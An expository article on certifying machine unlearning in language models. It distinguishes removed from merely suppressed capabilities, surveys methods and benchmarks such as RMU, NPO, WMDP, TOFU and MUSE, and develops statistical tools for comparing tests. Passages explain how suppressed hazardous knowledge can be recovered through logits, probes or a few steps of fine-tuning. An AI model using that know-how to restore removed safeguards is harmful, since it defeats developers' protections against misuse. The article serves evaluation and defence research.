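# Which tests can certify that a capability was removed from a language model, not just hidden

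## What it means to remove a capability

Machine unlearning means changing a trained language model so that it loses something it acquired in training, such as a person's private details, the text of a novel, or knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). What it has learned is spread over billions of numbers, called weights, so nobody can simply find an entry and delete it. The sure way to get a model without the material is to train a new one on the remaining data, but for a large model this costs too much to repeat at every request. Developers therefore adjust the trained model instead, and then have to show that the adjustment worked.

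Suppose a developer does this for dangerous biology, and the model now fails every question on the subject. Has the knowledge gone? The failures alone cannot settle it, because a model that never held the knowledge fails, and so does a model that holds it and has learned not to give it out. (If the questions are multiple-choice with four options, failing *every* one is a bad sign. A model that is merely guessing gets a quarter of them right, and its chance of missing 100 in a row is less than one in a trillion.)

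A capability has been *removed* from a model if restoring it is no easier than teaching it to a comparable model that never had it. A capability is *suppressed* if the model no longer shows it in ordinary use but still contains what the capability depends on. The comparable model, called the *reference model*, is trained in the same way but without the material to be forgotten; some papers call it the oracle or the retrained model. Two datasets, the *forget set* and the *retain set*, represent what the model should lose and what it should keep.

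Removal in this sense is a comparison, and a removed capability may still be easy to teach. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives an example in which a model trained entirely without a data set still gains the capability after one step of further training. How hard a capability is to restore by further training is a separate property, called tamper resistance.

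### A table behind a gate

A hypothetical model consists of a table of 1,000 forbidden facts and a gate. When the model receives a four-choice question, it looks up the answer, which then appears in its hidden states, the intermediate numbers that pass from layer to layer. The gate multiplies this signal by a number $g$ between 0 and 1. The resulting logits, the scores the model gives each possible next token, are $5g$ for the right option and 0 for each of the other three. Sampling picks the right option with probability $e^{5g}/(e^{5g}+3)$, which is 98% with the gate open ($g=1$) and 25%, the same as guessing, with the gate shut ($g=0$).

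Suppose the gate is slightly open, at $g=0.01$. The model's sampled answers are then right 25.9% of the time, and a tester who sees only that text would need about 8,000 answers before the excess over chance reached two standard errors. Ten questions are enough for a tester who sees the logits, because the right option always ranks first. An interface that lets users turn off the randomness in sampling reveals the same ranking in text. Tests on sampled text and tests on logits are both *output tests*.

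When the gate is completely shut, the logits are also equal across the possible answers. If the gate comes after the look-up, the answer is still in the hidden states just before the gate, and a *probe*, a small model trained to read information from a larger model's hidden states, can detect it. If the gate comes earlier and blanks the question before the look-up, the answer never reaches the hidden states, so the probe finds nothing even though the table still contains the answer.

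Anyone who has the weights can read the table or set $g$ back to 1. They can also recover the facts without finding the gate, because training on ten of them raises $g$ and brings back the other 990. If the developer had emptied the table, the same training would have taught the model only those ten. In a *fine-tuning test*, the tester trains the model on data that do not contain the 990 facts, then scores it on them. In a *relearning test*, the tester trains on the forgotten material itself and compares the speed of recovery with the reference model's.

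| What the tester has | Gate at $g=0.01$ | Late gate, shut | Early gate, shut | Emptied table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled text | 26% right | 25% right | 25% right | 25% right |
| Logits | right answer on top | all level | all level | all level |
| Hidden states | answer readable | answer readable | nothing | nothing |
| Weights | all 1,000 facts | all 1,000 facts | all 1,000 facts | nothing |

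Real models have no such tidy table or single gate, and probing or fine-tuning them gives less clear results. But the toy example shows why a claim of removal has to specify an *adversary class*, the family of tests that the claim must survive, defined by the tester's access, data and budget. Two testers who can both read only the model's text output belong to different classes if one has 8,000 answers and the other has fifty.

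### How developers try to do it

The simplest method is gradient ascent. Ordinary training adjusts the model to lower its prediction error, while gradient ascent adjusts it to raise the error on the forget set, in the hope of undoing what training did there. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) reported that this worked on chosen passages with little harm to larger models. But the error can grow without limit, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that gradient ascent alone soon left a model producing gibberish. Developers therefore usually add a term that keeps the error low on the retain set.

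Zhang and colleagues proposed an alternative, NPO, based on preference training, in which a developer shows a model a better and a worse answer and trains it to favour the better one. NPO uses only the worse answers, which are the forget set. If $r$ is the current probability of a forget-set answer divided by its probability before unlearning, the loss is the average of $\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1+r^{\beta})$, where $\beta$ is a positive setting. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent with each example weighted by $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$. This weight starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the answer becomes less likely.

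RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) acts on a model's hidden states. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) train the model so that, at one chosen layer, its hidden states on hazardous text move towards a large vector in a fixed random direction, while those on harmless text stay where they were. On hazardous text, later layers then receive a large, meaningless signal instead of a usable one. Training changes only three layers, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". In the toy example, that would make RMU a gate.

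Training for tamper resistance is meant for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) starts from a model that already has a safeguard, simulates fine-tuning attacks on it during training, and adjusts the weights to counter them. *DETER* (2026) intervenes earlier, suppressing the learning of the target subject during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) aims to keep a released model from acquiring abilities it never had. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that dozens of steps of adversarial fine-tuning have consistently been enough to undo even the best defences added after pretraining.

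### What the benchmarks score

Three benchmarks supply most of the numbers in this field, and they score different things.

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of 3,668 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, developed by Li and colleagues. The questions cover precursors and components of dangerous knowledge, and topics close to it, so publishing them reveals little that is dangerous. The model's answer is whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest logit, and its score is the share of questions it answers correctly. The unlearning method RMU lowered the biology score of Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, from 63.7% to 31.2%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

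Checking the top logit would detect the toy model's gate at $g=0.01$ but miss either gate once it was shut. The WMDP score also has no reference model and is instead compared with chance, 25%. Chance is an awkward baseline for removal, because a model that had read plenty of ordinary biology and no dangerous biology would probably beat it on some of the questions. Pushing a model's score down to chance can therefore remove harmless knowledge too, and RMU did wipe out much introductory virology.

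*TOFU* does have a reference model. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with twenty questions and answers about each, and fine-tuned small open models on all of them. The task is to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors are fictional, the models can have learned about them only from this fine-tuning, so the experimenters can build the reference model by fine-tuning the same base model on only the remaining authors.

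For each question about a forgotten author, the tester computes a *truth ratio*, the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a paraphrased right one, with a correction for length. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the unlearned model's ratios with the reference model's, using the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. The resulting p-value is the "forget quality", and a high value is good because it means the test did not detect a difference between the models. A separate "model utility" score combines nine measurements on the retained authors, real authors and world facts.

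A high p-value is weaker evidence than it sounds, particularly with few questions. With two authors there are only forty questions, so the two curves can differ by about 0.3 before the test rejects at the usual 5% level. None of the four simple methods that Maini and colleagues tried passed even this lenient test.

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real text. It tests methods for making models with seven billion weights forget either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books, and scores the results on six criteria. The first two are whether the model continues a passage word for word and whether it answers questions about the content, both measured by overlap with the true text. The third, privacy leakage, is whether an outsider can detect that the forget set was in the training data. The other three, which matter to the developer, are whether the model keeps its other knowledge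 and how well the method handles large forget sets and successive requests.

The leakage score needs the reference model. An attacker tries to separate forget-set text from similar text the model never saw, using how well the model predicts each; the attacker's success is a number called the AUC, where 0.5 is guessing. MUSE reports

$$\frac{\text{AUC}(\text{unlearned}) - \text{AUC}(\text{reference})}{\text{AUC}(\text{reference})},$$

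which should be near zero. It can miss on either side. If the model still predicts the forgotten text too well, the training shows, and if it predicts that text abnormally badly, the unlearning shows. Most of the eight methods that Lee and colleagues tried cut memorisation to some degree, and only one avoided severe leakage. The memory scores have no such correction: lower always counts as better, even below what the reference model would score.

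### Erasing data and erasing an ability

So far "the material to be forgotten" has meant both data and abilities. An author may want her book removed from a model, while a government worried about pathogens wants an ability removed and does not much care which documents it came from.

In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of specific training data. They define unlearning as exact if the resulting model has the same probability distribution as one trained on everything except the forget set. They use an example to show how this differs from removing a capability. A company trains a model, without permission, on worked mathematics solutions that another firm's model produced, and later has to unlearn them. Afterwards the model fails on every exercise in the set but can still do mathematics.

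Whether that counts as success depends on the reference model. Suppose the unlearned model solves 80% of fresh problems. If the reference model solves only 50%, the worked solutions taught a skill that carries over to new problems, and the unlearned model still has it. If the reference model also solves 80%, the company may well have met the request, because the model learned mathematics from other sources and the request does not require removing that knowledge. In the toy example, deleting the row "17 × 24 = 408" does not affect a multiplication routine elsewhere in the model.

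Erasing the influence of particular documents is not enough to remove a dangerous ability. A developer could erase every trace of ten virology papers and leave a model that learned the same methods from a textbook. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that a request to remove a fact or a capability may not correspond to any identifiable part of the training data, and that a convenient forget set can leave out records that contributed. The reference model for an ability must therefore be trained without anything that teaches it, and somebody has to decide what that includes. Forgetting how to make a bomb, for example, could cover only the step-by-step instructions or the relevant chemistry too. Yoon and colleagues regard this as a policy choice, and they therefore class WMDP as a measure of capability suppression. They are right that the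 training data cannot settle the boundary, but once somebody has drawn it, the comparison with a reference model works for an ability as well. A developer can filter out the data inside the boundary, train a reference model on the rest, and compare the two models. Training a reference model is expensive, which is one reason most of the experiments use small or mid-sized models.

### Levels, intentions and claims

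*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of removal, each matched to a stronger attacker. The weakest is behavioural suppression, where the model stops producing the material under standard prompts. This holds against someone who can only send ordinary queries. The second is "representation-level attenuation", which weakens the trace in the hidden states but may still allow partial recovery. This makes an attack harder for someone who also knows the model's design and what the developer did to it. The strongest is true forgetting, where the model matches one trained from scratch without the forget set, in both behaviour and internals. This holds against someone with the weights. No method reviewed in the paper achieves true forgetting.

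The ladder provides useful terms, but its middle rung is unreliable. The toy's early gate keeps the capability out of the hidden states but leaves the table full, so a tester who looked only at hidden states would place the toy far too high. The top rung is also an overstatement if "holds" means that an attacker cannot install the ability, since a model that never saw the data can still learn from it, sometimes quickly.

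Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, classify methods by whether their designers intend to remove a capability or suppress it. They list gradient ascent and NPO as removal and RMU as suppression. Yoon and colleagues instead classify gradient ascent and NPO as suppression of outputs. Both classifications can be defended, because a method's actual effect can differ from its intended one. Ren and colleagues themselves discuss evidence that methods meant to remove a capability may only suppress it.

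Xu and colleagues grade the claim of removal instead of the method. A claim passes only if the material's remaining influence stays under a threshold, fixed in advance, on every declared route by which the material could come out, under every declared condition of access and at every declared time. This comes close to what a *certificate* has to be, which is a claim that no test in a named adversary class does better than a named bound. One example is "no test that sees fifty sampled answers can tell this model from its reference model more than 55% of the time", where guessing would give 50%. The toy at $g=0.01$ qualifies for that certificate, with the emptied table as its reference, because the best such test is right about 53% of the time. But all 1,000 facts are still in the table, and a tester who is also allowed to see the logits needs about ten questions to find that out.

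## How to compare families of tests mathematically

Someone testing a claim of removal has to decide whether the model learned the material and the developer then removed it, or whether the model never learned it, which would make it a reference model. Each history could produce many different models, because training starts from random weights and takes its data in random order. Sampling text adds more randomness. So whatever the tester observes, such as fifty answers, a set of logits or the number of training steps before a score recovers, has a probability distribution $P$ under the first history and $Q$ under the second. The observation can't distinguish the histories if $P$ and $Q$ are identical, and a single observation is enough if they never overlap. Real cases fall between these extremes, and the mathematics for them comes mostly from the statistics of the 1950s and 1960s and from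 recent work on data privacy.

### One curve for two kinds of error

A test can go wrong in two ways. It can flag a model that never learned the material, which is a false alarm, or clear a model that did, which is a miss. Let $\phi(x)$ be the probability that the test flags the model after observing $x$. The lowest miss rate that any test can reach with a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$ is

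$$\inf\{\,1-\mathbb{E}_P[\phi] \;:\; \mathbb{E}_Q[\phi]\le\alpha\,\}.$$

Dong, Roth and Su (2019) call this the trade-off function in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*. Their notation puts the distribution that determines the false alarm rate first, so strictly this one is $T(Q,P)$. Swapping the two error rates reflects the curve in the diagonal and gives $T(P,Q)$. Reflection preserves which of two curves is lower, so $T(P,Q)$ can stand for either in comparisons.

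The curve is convex, never rises, and never goes above the line $1-\alpha$, which is the result of ignoring the evidence and flagging models at random. The lower the curve, the easier it is to tell the histories apart. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test ranks observations by how much more likely they are under $P$ than under $Q$, and flags from the top of the ranking.

The largest vertical gap between the random line and the curve is the *total variation distance* (TV). It is also the largest difference between the probabilities $P$ and $Q$ assign to any one event. If both histories are equally likely beforehand, the best test is right with probability $(1+\text{TV})/2$, so certifying that no test is right more than 55% of the time is the same as certifying that TV is at most 0.1.

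However, the same TV can correspond to very different detection rates. Suppose that a tenth of the models with something removed carry an unmistakable trace, and the rest look exactly like reference models. The TV is 0.1, and a tester who tolerates 1% false alarms catches 11% of the models with something removed. If the scores instead follow a bell curve and removal shifts every score slightly, by enough to give the same TV, the same tester catches only 2%.

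Dong and colleagues built their framework for differential privacy, a guarantee that someone who sees a computation's output can hardly tell whether the data included a particular person's record. A computation $M$ satisfies $f$-differential privacy, or $f$-DP, if $T(M(S),M(S'))\ge f$ for every pair of datasets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one record. A certificate of removal can take the same form, $T(P,Q)\ge f$, for a curve $f$ fixed in advance. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (Pandey, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) does this for regression models, with the retrained model as the reference.

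The usual choice for $f$ is the curve for telling a standard normal distribution from one whose mean is $\mu$ higher, on the strength of a single draw. The best test flags any draw above a cut-off. A false-alarm rate of $\alpha$ puts the cut-off at $\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal, and a miss is a draw from the higher distribution that falls below it. So

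$$G_\mu(\alpha)=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-\mu\big).$$

Dong and colleagues regard $\mu=0.5$ as reasonably private and $\mu=1$ as borderline. They call $\mu=3$ "basically non-private" because a tester can then keep both error rates at 7%.

In the toy model with its gate at $g=0.01$, $\mu$ grows with the square root of the number of sampled answers. Fifty answers separate the gated model from the emptied table by about 0.15 standard errors, so the curve is close to $G_{0.15}$ and the tester learns almost nothing. With 8,000 answers, the separation is about 2 standard errors, and both error rates can be as low as 16%.

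### Smaller families of tests

The trade-off function takes the best of all possible tests, and no real tester has all of them. For a restricted family $\mathcal{F}$, the corresponding curve is

$$T_{\mathcal{F}}(P,Q)(\alpha)=\text{the lowest miss rate of any test in }\mathcal{F}\text{ with a false-alarm rate of at most }\alpha.$$

A smaller family offers fewer candidates for the lowest miss rate. If every test in $\mathcal{F}$ also belongs to $\mathcal{G}$, then

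$$T_{\mathcal{F}}\;\ge\;T_{\mathcal{G}}\;\ge\;T.$$

Shrinking the family can therefore only raise the curve, which makes removal look more successful. If a small family of tests distinguishes the model from its reference, every family that contains it does too, so the removal claim fails however many tests are added. A pass shows only that the small family found no difference, and a larger family might still find one.

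A family of tests can be small because its tests have access to little information or because they can do little with it. These two restrictions behave differently. The first has a clean theory that starts with David Blackwell.

### When one observation can replace another

Suppose one tester has a model's logits and another has only text sampled from them. The first can do anything the second can, by sampling text from the logits and running the second tester's test on it. In general, one observation is *sufficient* for another if the same procedure, which may be random, turns the first into something with the distribution of the second, whichever history is true. If the first observation has distribution $P$ under one history and $Q$ under the other, and the second has $P'$ and $Q'$, then $(P,Q)$ is sufficient for $(P',Q')$ if there is a single procedure $K$ with $KP=P'$ and $KQ=Q'$.

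By Blackwell's theorem (1951, 1953), one observation is sufficient for another if and only if it allows at least as high an expected payoff in *every* decision problem. In the version restated in *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (Bertschinger and Rauh, 2013), a decision problem consists of prior probabilities for the hypotheses, a list of possible actions, and a payoff for each action under each hypothesis.

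If the first tester can simulate the second tester's observation, the first can copy any strategy that uses it, and so do at least as well under any payoffs. The converse is more surprising: if the first tester can do at least as well under all payoffs, such a simulation must exist. Wang (2026), in *Complementary Information Sources*, describes a geometric way to see this. Each strategy is a point whose coordinates are the probabilities of each action under each hypothesis. The points available to one tester form a convex set, and the expected payoff is linear in the point. If the second tester had a strategy outside the first tester's set, a flat surface would separate that strategy from the set, and its slope would define payoffs under which the second tester does better. If no such payoffs exist, the first tester's set contains all of the second's strategies. One of these is to report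 the observation, so the first tester can simulate the observation by copying that strategy.

With only two hypotheses, we don't need to check every decision problem. Dong and colleagues cite another theorem of Blackwell's, that $(P,Q)$ is sufficient for $(P',Q')$ if and only if $T(P,Q)\le T(P',Q')$ at every false-alarm rate, where $T$ is the curve of misses against false alarms. This works because the curve determines the answer to each decision problem. If the model has learned the material with prior probability $\lambda$, the lowest achievable chance of error is the minimum over $\alpha$ of $(1-\lambda)\alpha+\lambda\,T(\alpha)$. Each $\lambda$ gives a straight line that touches the curve from below, and together these lines completely determine a convex curve. *Infinitely divisible privacy and beyond I* (2025) sets out this duality for $f$-DP and credits the statistician Erik Torgersen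 with the idea.

Two curves can also cross. Neither observation is then sufficient for the other, and which test is stronger depends on the false-alarm rate the tester will accept. *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that is easy to adapt to tests of a model. One test returns a score $s$ between 0 and 1, spread evenly if the model never learned the material and with density $\tfrac12+s$ if it did. Another returns yes or no, with a 50% chance of yes if the model never learned the material and 63% if it did. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the score detects 7.4% of the models that learned the material and the yes-or-no test detects 6.3%. At a 50% false-alarm rate, the score detects 62.5% and the yes-or-no test 63%.

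Two tests that can't be ranked on a single run can sometimes be ranked when each is repeated. Mu and colleagues show that a large enough batch of independent scores is sufficient for an equally large batch of yes-or-no answers, even though one score is not sufficient for one answer. Blackwell asked in 1951 whether this could happen, and Torgersen gave examples in 1970. A ranking of single tests may therefore not apply to testers who can run them many times.

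### The order of access

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on any input and compute its hidden states at every layer, up to and including the logits. Anyone who has the logits can sample text from them. Each step uses only what the tester already has, together with inputs and random numbers that are unrelated to the model's history. So the weights are sufficient for the hidden states, these for the logits, and these for text. Dong and colleagues prove that processing an observation can never lower its trade-off curve, which gives

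$$T_{\text{text}}\;\ge\;T_{\text{logits}}\;\ge\;T_{\text{hidden states}}\;\ge\;T_{\text{weights}}.$$

If $T\ge f$ holds for a model at the level of its weights, the inequality also holds at every other level. The converse does not hold, as the two shut gates in the toy example show.

The middle of this chain holds only if "hidden states" means the hidden states at all layers. Someone who sees only a middle layer's hidden states cannot work out the logits without the weights of the later layers and the matrix that turns the last hidden state into logits. Two models can therefore agree at that layer and still produce different logits, so a probe on one layer, even a perfect one, is not automatically a stronger test than reading the logits.

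Fine-tuning looks as though it should come on top of all this, since it does something to the model instead of just looking at it. But the fine-tuned weights are

$$W'=A(W,D,R),$$

where $A$ is the training procedure, $W$ the original weights, $D$ the training data and $R$ the random numbers that set the order of the data. If $D$ and $R$ are independent of the model's history, $W'$ is just another processed version of $W$. So are the fine-tuned model's answers, its whole learning curve, and the number of steps it needs to relearn the material. By the same result as before, the trade-off curve for any of these lies on or above the curve for $W$. Fine-tuning can reveal nothing about the model's history that unlimited analysis of the weights could not.

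The independence condition is mild. A tester may train on the forget set, which is the same text under both histories, and may choose the data after studying the weights. The developer's training logs would violate the condition, because they reveal which history occurred even without access to the model.

If a developer sells fine-tuning through an interface that returns only text, a tester can fine-tune the model without having its weights. This tester ranks above one who has only the original model's text, since training for zero steps gives the same text, and below one who has the weights. Neither this tester nor one who has the hidden states ranks above the other. The toy model's early gate leaves no trace in the hidden states, but fine-tuning opens it. A probe, however, can detect a trace in the hidden states that never affects the text, before or after training.

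### What the weaker view costs

Sufficiency is all or nothing, and a developer who can afford only output tests will want to know how much they miss. Lucien Le Cam's answer, from 1964, was the *deficiency*. Let $(P,Q)$ now be the finer observation and $(P',Q')$ the coarser one. As Mariucci (2016), in *Le Cam theory on the comparison of statistical models*, defines it, the deficiency of the coarser observation with respect to the finer one is

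$$\delta=\inf_K\,\max\{\text{TV}(KP',P),\;\text{TV}(KQ',Q)\}.$$

The tester with the coarser observation tries to simulate the finer one, using the best possible procedure $K$, and the deficiency $\delta$ measures how far the simulation is from the real observation under whichever history it fits worse. A deficiency of zero is Blackwell's sufficiency. Le Cam also related positive deficiencies to losses in decision problems. In Wang's form of that result, if payoffs run from 0 to 1, $\delta$ is exactly the largest expected payoff, over all decision problems, that a tester can lose by having the coarser observation instead of the finer one.

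Mariucci remarks that people have rarely managed to calculate a deficiency exactly. A lower bound, however, takes only the triangle inequality. Let $K$ be any procedure for faking the finer observation, and let $e$ be the larger of its two errors. Then

$$\text{TV}(P,Q)\le \text{TV}(P,KP')+\text{TV}(KP',KQ')+\text{TV}(KQ',Q)\le 2e+\text{TV}(P',Q').$$

The middle term shrinks to $\text{TV}(P',Q')$ or less because adding noise never increases total variation, a fact that Wang also proves. Since this holds for every $K$,

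$$\delta\;\ge\;\frac{\text{TV}(P,Q)-\text{TV}(P',Q')}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is how much more often a tester guesses the history correctly with the finer observation than with the coarser one, when both histories are equally likely beforehand.

As an invented example, suppose that a score computed from the logits separates unlearned models from reference models by $\mu=0.3$ standard deviations, and that relearning time, on a suitable scale, separates them by $\mu=3$. If both measures are normally distributed with the same variance in each group, the total variation distance (TV) between the groups is $2\Phi(\mu/2)-1$.

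| Observation | Separation $\mu$ | Caught at 5% false alarms | Total variation | Right at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit score | 0.3 | 9% | 0.12 | 56% |
| Relearning time | 3 | 91% | 0.87 | 93% |

The deficiency of the logit score with respect to relearning time is at least $(0.87-0.12)/2$, or about 0.37, and at most $0.44\times0.87$, or about 0.38. The upper bound holds because a tester with only the logit score can guess the history, with a 44% chance of error, and then simulate a relearning time typical of that history. A regulator who gains 1 for a correct decision and 0 otherwise would be right 56% of the time using the logit score, compared with 93% using relearning time.

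In the other direction the deficiency is zero. Multiplying the rescaled relearning time by 0.1 and adding normal noise with variance 0.99 gives a number with the same distribution as the logit score under each of the two histories. This number is exactly as informative about the histories as the logit score, which is all that sufficiency requires, although it doesn't recover the model's actual logits.

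A hundred independent logit scores would reach the same separation as one relearning time, because $\sqrt{100}\times0.3=3$, but they would have to come from a hundred separately trained models. Asking the same model more questions averages out only the variation between questions, not the variation between training runs. *On the Information Contained in Additional Observations* (Le Cam, 1974) uses deficiency to measure the value of extra data. It gives infinite-dimensional examples in which one more observation remains worth at least a fixed amount, however many the statistician already has.

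### More than two histories

An auditor may want to distinguish three histories: the model never learned the material, the developer removed it, or the developer only suppressed it. Comparing the trade-off curves for each pair of histories doesn't work for this.

Suppose there are three possible histories and two hypothetical instruments for telling them apart. The first names the true history half the time and otherwise returns a blank. The second always names one of the two false histories, chosen at random. For any pair of histories, each instrument identifies the true one half the time and gives no information otherwise, so their curves coincide. But when all three histories are equally likely, an auditor asked for the true one is right two-thirds of the time with the first instrument and only half the time with the second. An auditor asked for a history that can be ruled out is right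 five-sixths of the time with the first instrument and always with the second. Each instrument is better for one of these tasks, so neither is sufficient for the other, and comparing them on pairs of histories would not reveal this.

Bertschinger and Rauh go further by allowing every decision with two options, including ones that group histories together, such as "never learned" against "anything else". Such decisions are enough to establish sufficiency when there are two hypotheses, but not when there are three or more. Similarly, *Composition Theorems for f-Differential Privacy* (2025) observes, citing Blackwell, that two-way testing does not seem to extend to privacy problems with many secrets. Checking a removal claim with $T(P,Q)\ge f$ against one reference model is a two-way test, which is adequate as long as the question involves only two hypotheses.

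Auditors also rarely commit to one test before they know what they need to find out. Wang compares sets of observations from which a decision maker picks one after learning the decision problem. Suppose one test shows only whether the model never learned the material, and another shows only whether the developer suppressed it. A third test runs one of these two, chosen by a coin toss, and reports which one it ran. Neither of the first two tests alone is as good as the third in every problem. But an auditor who can choose between them does at least as well as with the third, because picking the better test is at least as good as leaving the choice to chance. Wang proves more generally that if a set of tests is at least as good as some benchmark in every decision problem, then a lottery over the set, with fixed odds and the chosen test disclosed, is sufficient for the benchmark. If the set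 falls short of the benchmark, the shortfall equals the deficiency of the best such lottery. These results assume that the auditor can run only one test from the set. An auditor who can run several and combine the results may do better.

### When computation is not free

So far we have assumed that testers have unlimited time to think. Under that assumption, access to the weights ranks highest and fine-tuning looks redundant. Suppose the toy model's table is encrypted and the key is stored elsewhere in the weights, where the model uses it whenever the gate is open. Unlimited time would let an analyst find the key. In practice, the analyst sees a billion meaningless numbers, but can still recover the other 990 facts by training the model on ten of them.

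Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a way to measure the difference. They start with a *predictive family* $\mathcal{V}$, the set of prediction rules that an observer is able to use. If the observer has to predict $Y$ from $X$, the remaining uncertainty is the lowest average surprise any rule in the family achieves,

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{h\in\mathcal{V}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log h[X](Y)\big],$$

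where $h[X](Y)$ is the probability that rule $h$ gives to the true value after seeing $X$. The usable information is the reduction in uncertainty compared with seeing nothing:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X).$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible rule, this is Shannon's mutual information, which processing can never increase. For smaller families, processing can increase it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues give the example of messages encrypted with a known public key. The encrypted text is as informative as the plain text to an observer with unlimited computing power, but it tells anyone else almost nothing until somebody decrypts it.

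Fine-tuning can act like decryption, making facts already in the weights readable. The right answer to a four-choice question is worth 2 bits. An observer who takes the toy model's stated probabilities at face value gains 0 bits when the gate is shut and 1.97 bits after fine-tuning has fully opened it. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the general point about features computed from data, which make existing information more usable without creating any.

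A probe's result also depends on the family of predictors it belongs to. According to *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), a representation that encodes something in a highly nonlinear way may hold plenty of information about it but little that a given family of predictors can use. So a linear probe that finds nothing shows only that linear probes can use little of whatever information is there.

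The access order can fail for limited testers, because they may be unable to carry out one step in the proof that processing never helps. Let $t$ be the processing, here fine-tuning followed by a set of questions, and let $\phi$ be a test on its result. A tester with the weights matches $\phi$ by running $t$ first and then $\phi$, and this combined test has to belong to the tester's own family. If it does for every such $\phi$, the order holds. If it does not, because the tester lacks the compute for the training run or has only limited tools for inspecting weights, then the fine-tuned model's answers can give a lower curve than the weights do. A weights-based adversary class therefore includes the fine-tuning tests only if its budget covers them.

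Unlike the restricted trade-off curves, usable information can fall when the family of probes grows, because a larger family lowers both of the uncertainties in the definition, and usable information is the difference between them. Its advantage is that it can be estimated. Xu, Zhao and colleagues bound the error in terms of the number of examples and the complexity of the family, though the bound is loose in small samples. If the log-probabilities stay between −5 and 5, one of the bound's two terms is 0.77 nats for 1,000 examples at 90% confidence, while the answer to a four-choice question is worth 1.39 nats. For a rich family, the other term increases the bound further.

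A limited version of Blackwell's theorem would pair a smaller set of decision problems with a smaller set of permitted simulations. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling*, work out when such a pairing exists. They describe each problem by its value at every belief, meaning the best expected payoff available to someone who holds that belief. They show that a ranking of observations has both of Blackwell's readings, one in terms of payoffs and one in terms of added information, exactly when some class of value functions closed under taking maxima generates the ranking. Closure means that if two problems are in the class, so is the problem of facing whichever is worth more at the belief one has reached.

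For testers who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the class must then contain the problems with only one available action. The value of each is a linear function of belief. Maxima of these functions, and limits of such maxima, produce every convex function and so cover every decision problem. Any ranking that uses fewer problems and is strictly weaker than Blackwell's therefore loses one of the two readings.

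The yes-or-no test and the graded score from earlier illustrate this. A regulator who cares only about accuracy at even odds will rank the yes-or-no test first, by 56.5% to 56.25%. That ranking is correct for the regulator's purpose, but the yes-or-no test cannot simulate the score, and it catches fewer models than the score does at a 5% false-alarm rate. Yang and Yang's theorem restricts the decisions but does not limit the decision-maker's computing power, so it does not directly cover testers who cannot work out their own posterior beliefs. For those testers, the safe comparison is between restricted families, one test and one budget at a time.

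## The case for demanding that no test can tell the difference

Comparing the models against one restricted family of testers at a time is slow, and a tester outside those families may still find a difference. The alternative is to demand that the unlearned model's weights have nearly the same probability distribution as the reference model's. No test could then reliably tell the two apart.

The argument for this standard is that one guarantee about the weights covers prompting, probing, fine-tuning and any attack invented later, because processing the weights never makes the two histories easier to tell apart. *The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) includes relearning time among the measurements that a tester might use. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) points out that more computing power does not help the tester either,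 because the limit is statistical. Developers of open-weight models have the most to gain, since they can't recall a model when a new attack appears.

### The definition and its curve

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, gave the standard its usual form. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the distributions of the unlearned model's and the reference model's weights. The unlearning method is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-certified if, for every set $E$ of possible models,

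$$P(E)\le e^{\varepsilon}Q(E)+\delta\quad\text{and}\quad Q(E)\le e^{\varepsilon}P(E)+\delta.$$

Let $E$ be the set of models on which some attack succeeds. If the attack works on 2% of reference models, a certificate with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$ means that the attack works on at most 2.2% of unlearned models. With $\varepsilon=4$, the limit rises to 98%.

The same condition gives a trade-off curve. Suppose a test has a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$. The left-hand inequality, applied to the models that the test flags, says that it catches at most $e^{\varepsilon}\alpha+\delta$ of the unlearned models. The right-hand one, applied to the models it clears, gives a second limit. So the curve can never fall below either of two straight lines:

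$$\text{miss rate}\ge 1-(\delta+e^{\varepsilon}\alpha)\quad\text{and}\quad\text{miss rate}\ge\frac{1-\alpha-\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

If $\delta$ is negligible and the tester accepts 5% false alarms, $\varepsilon=1$ allows the tester to catch at most 14% of unlearned models.

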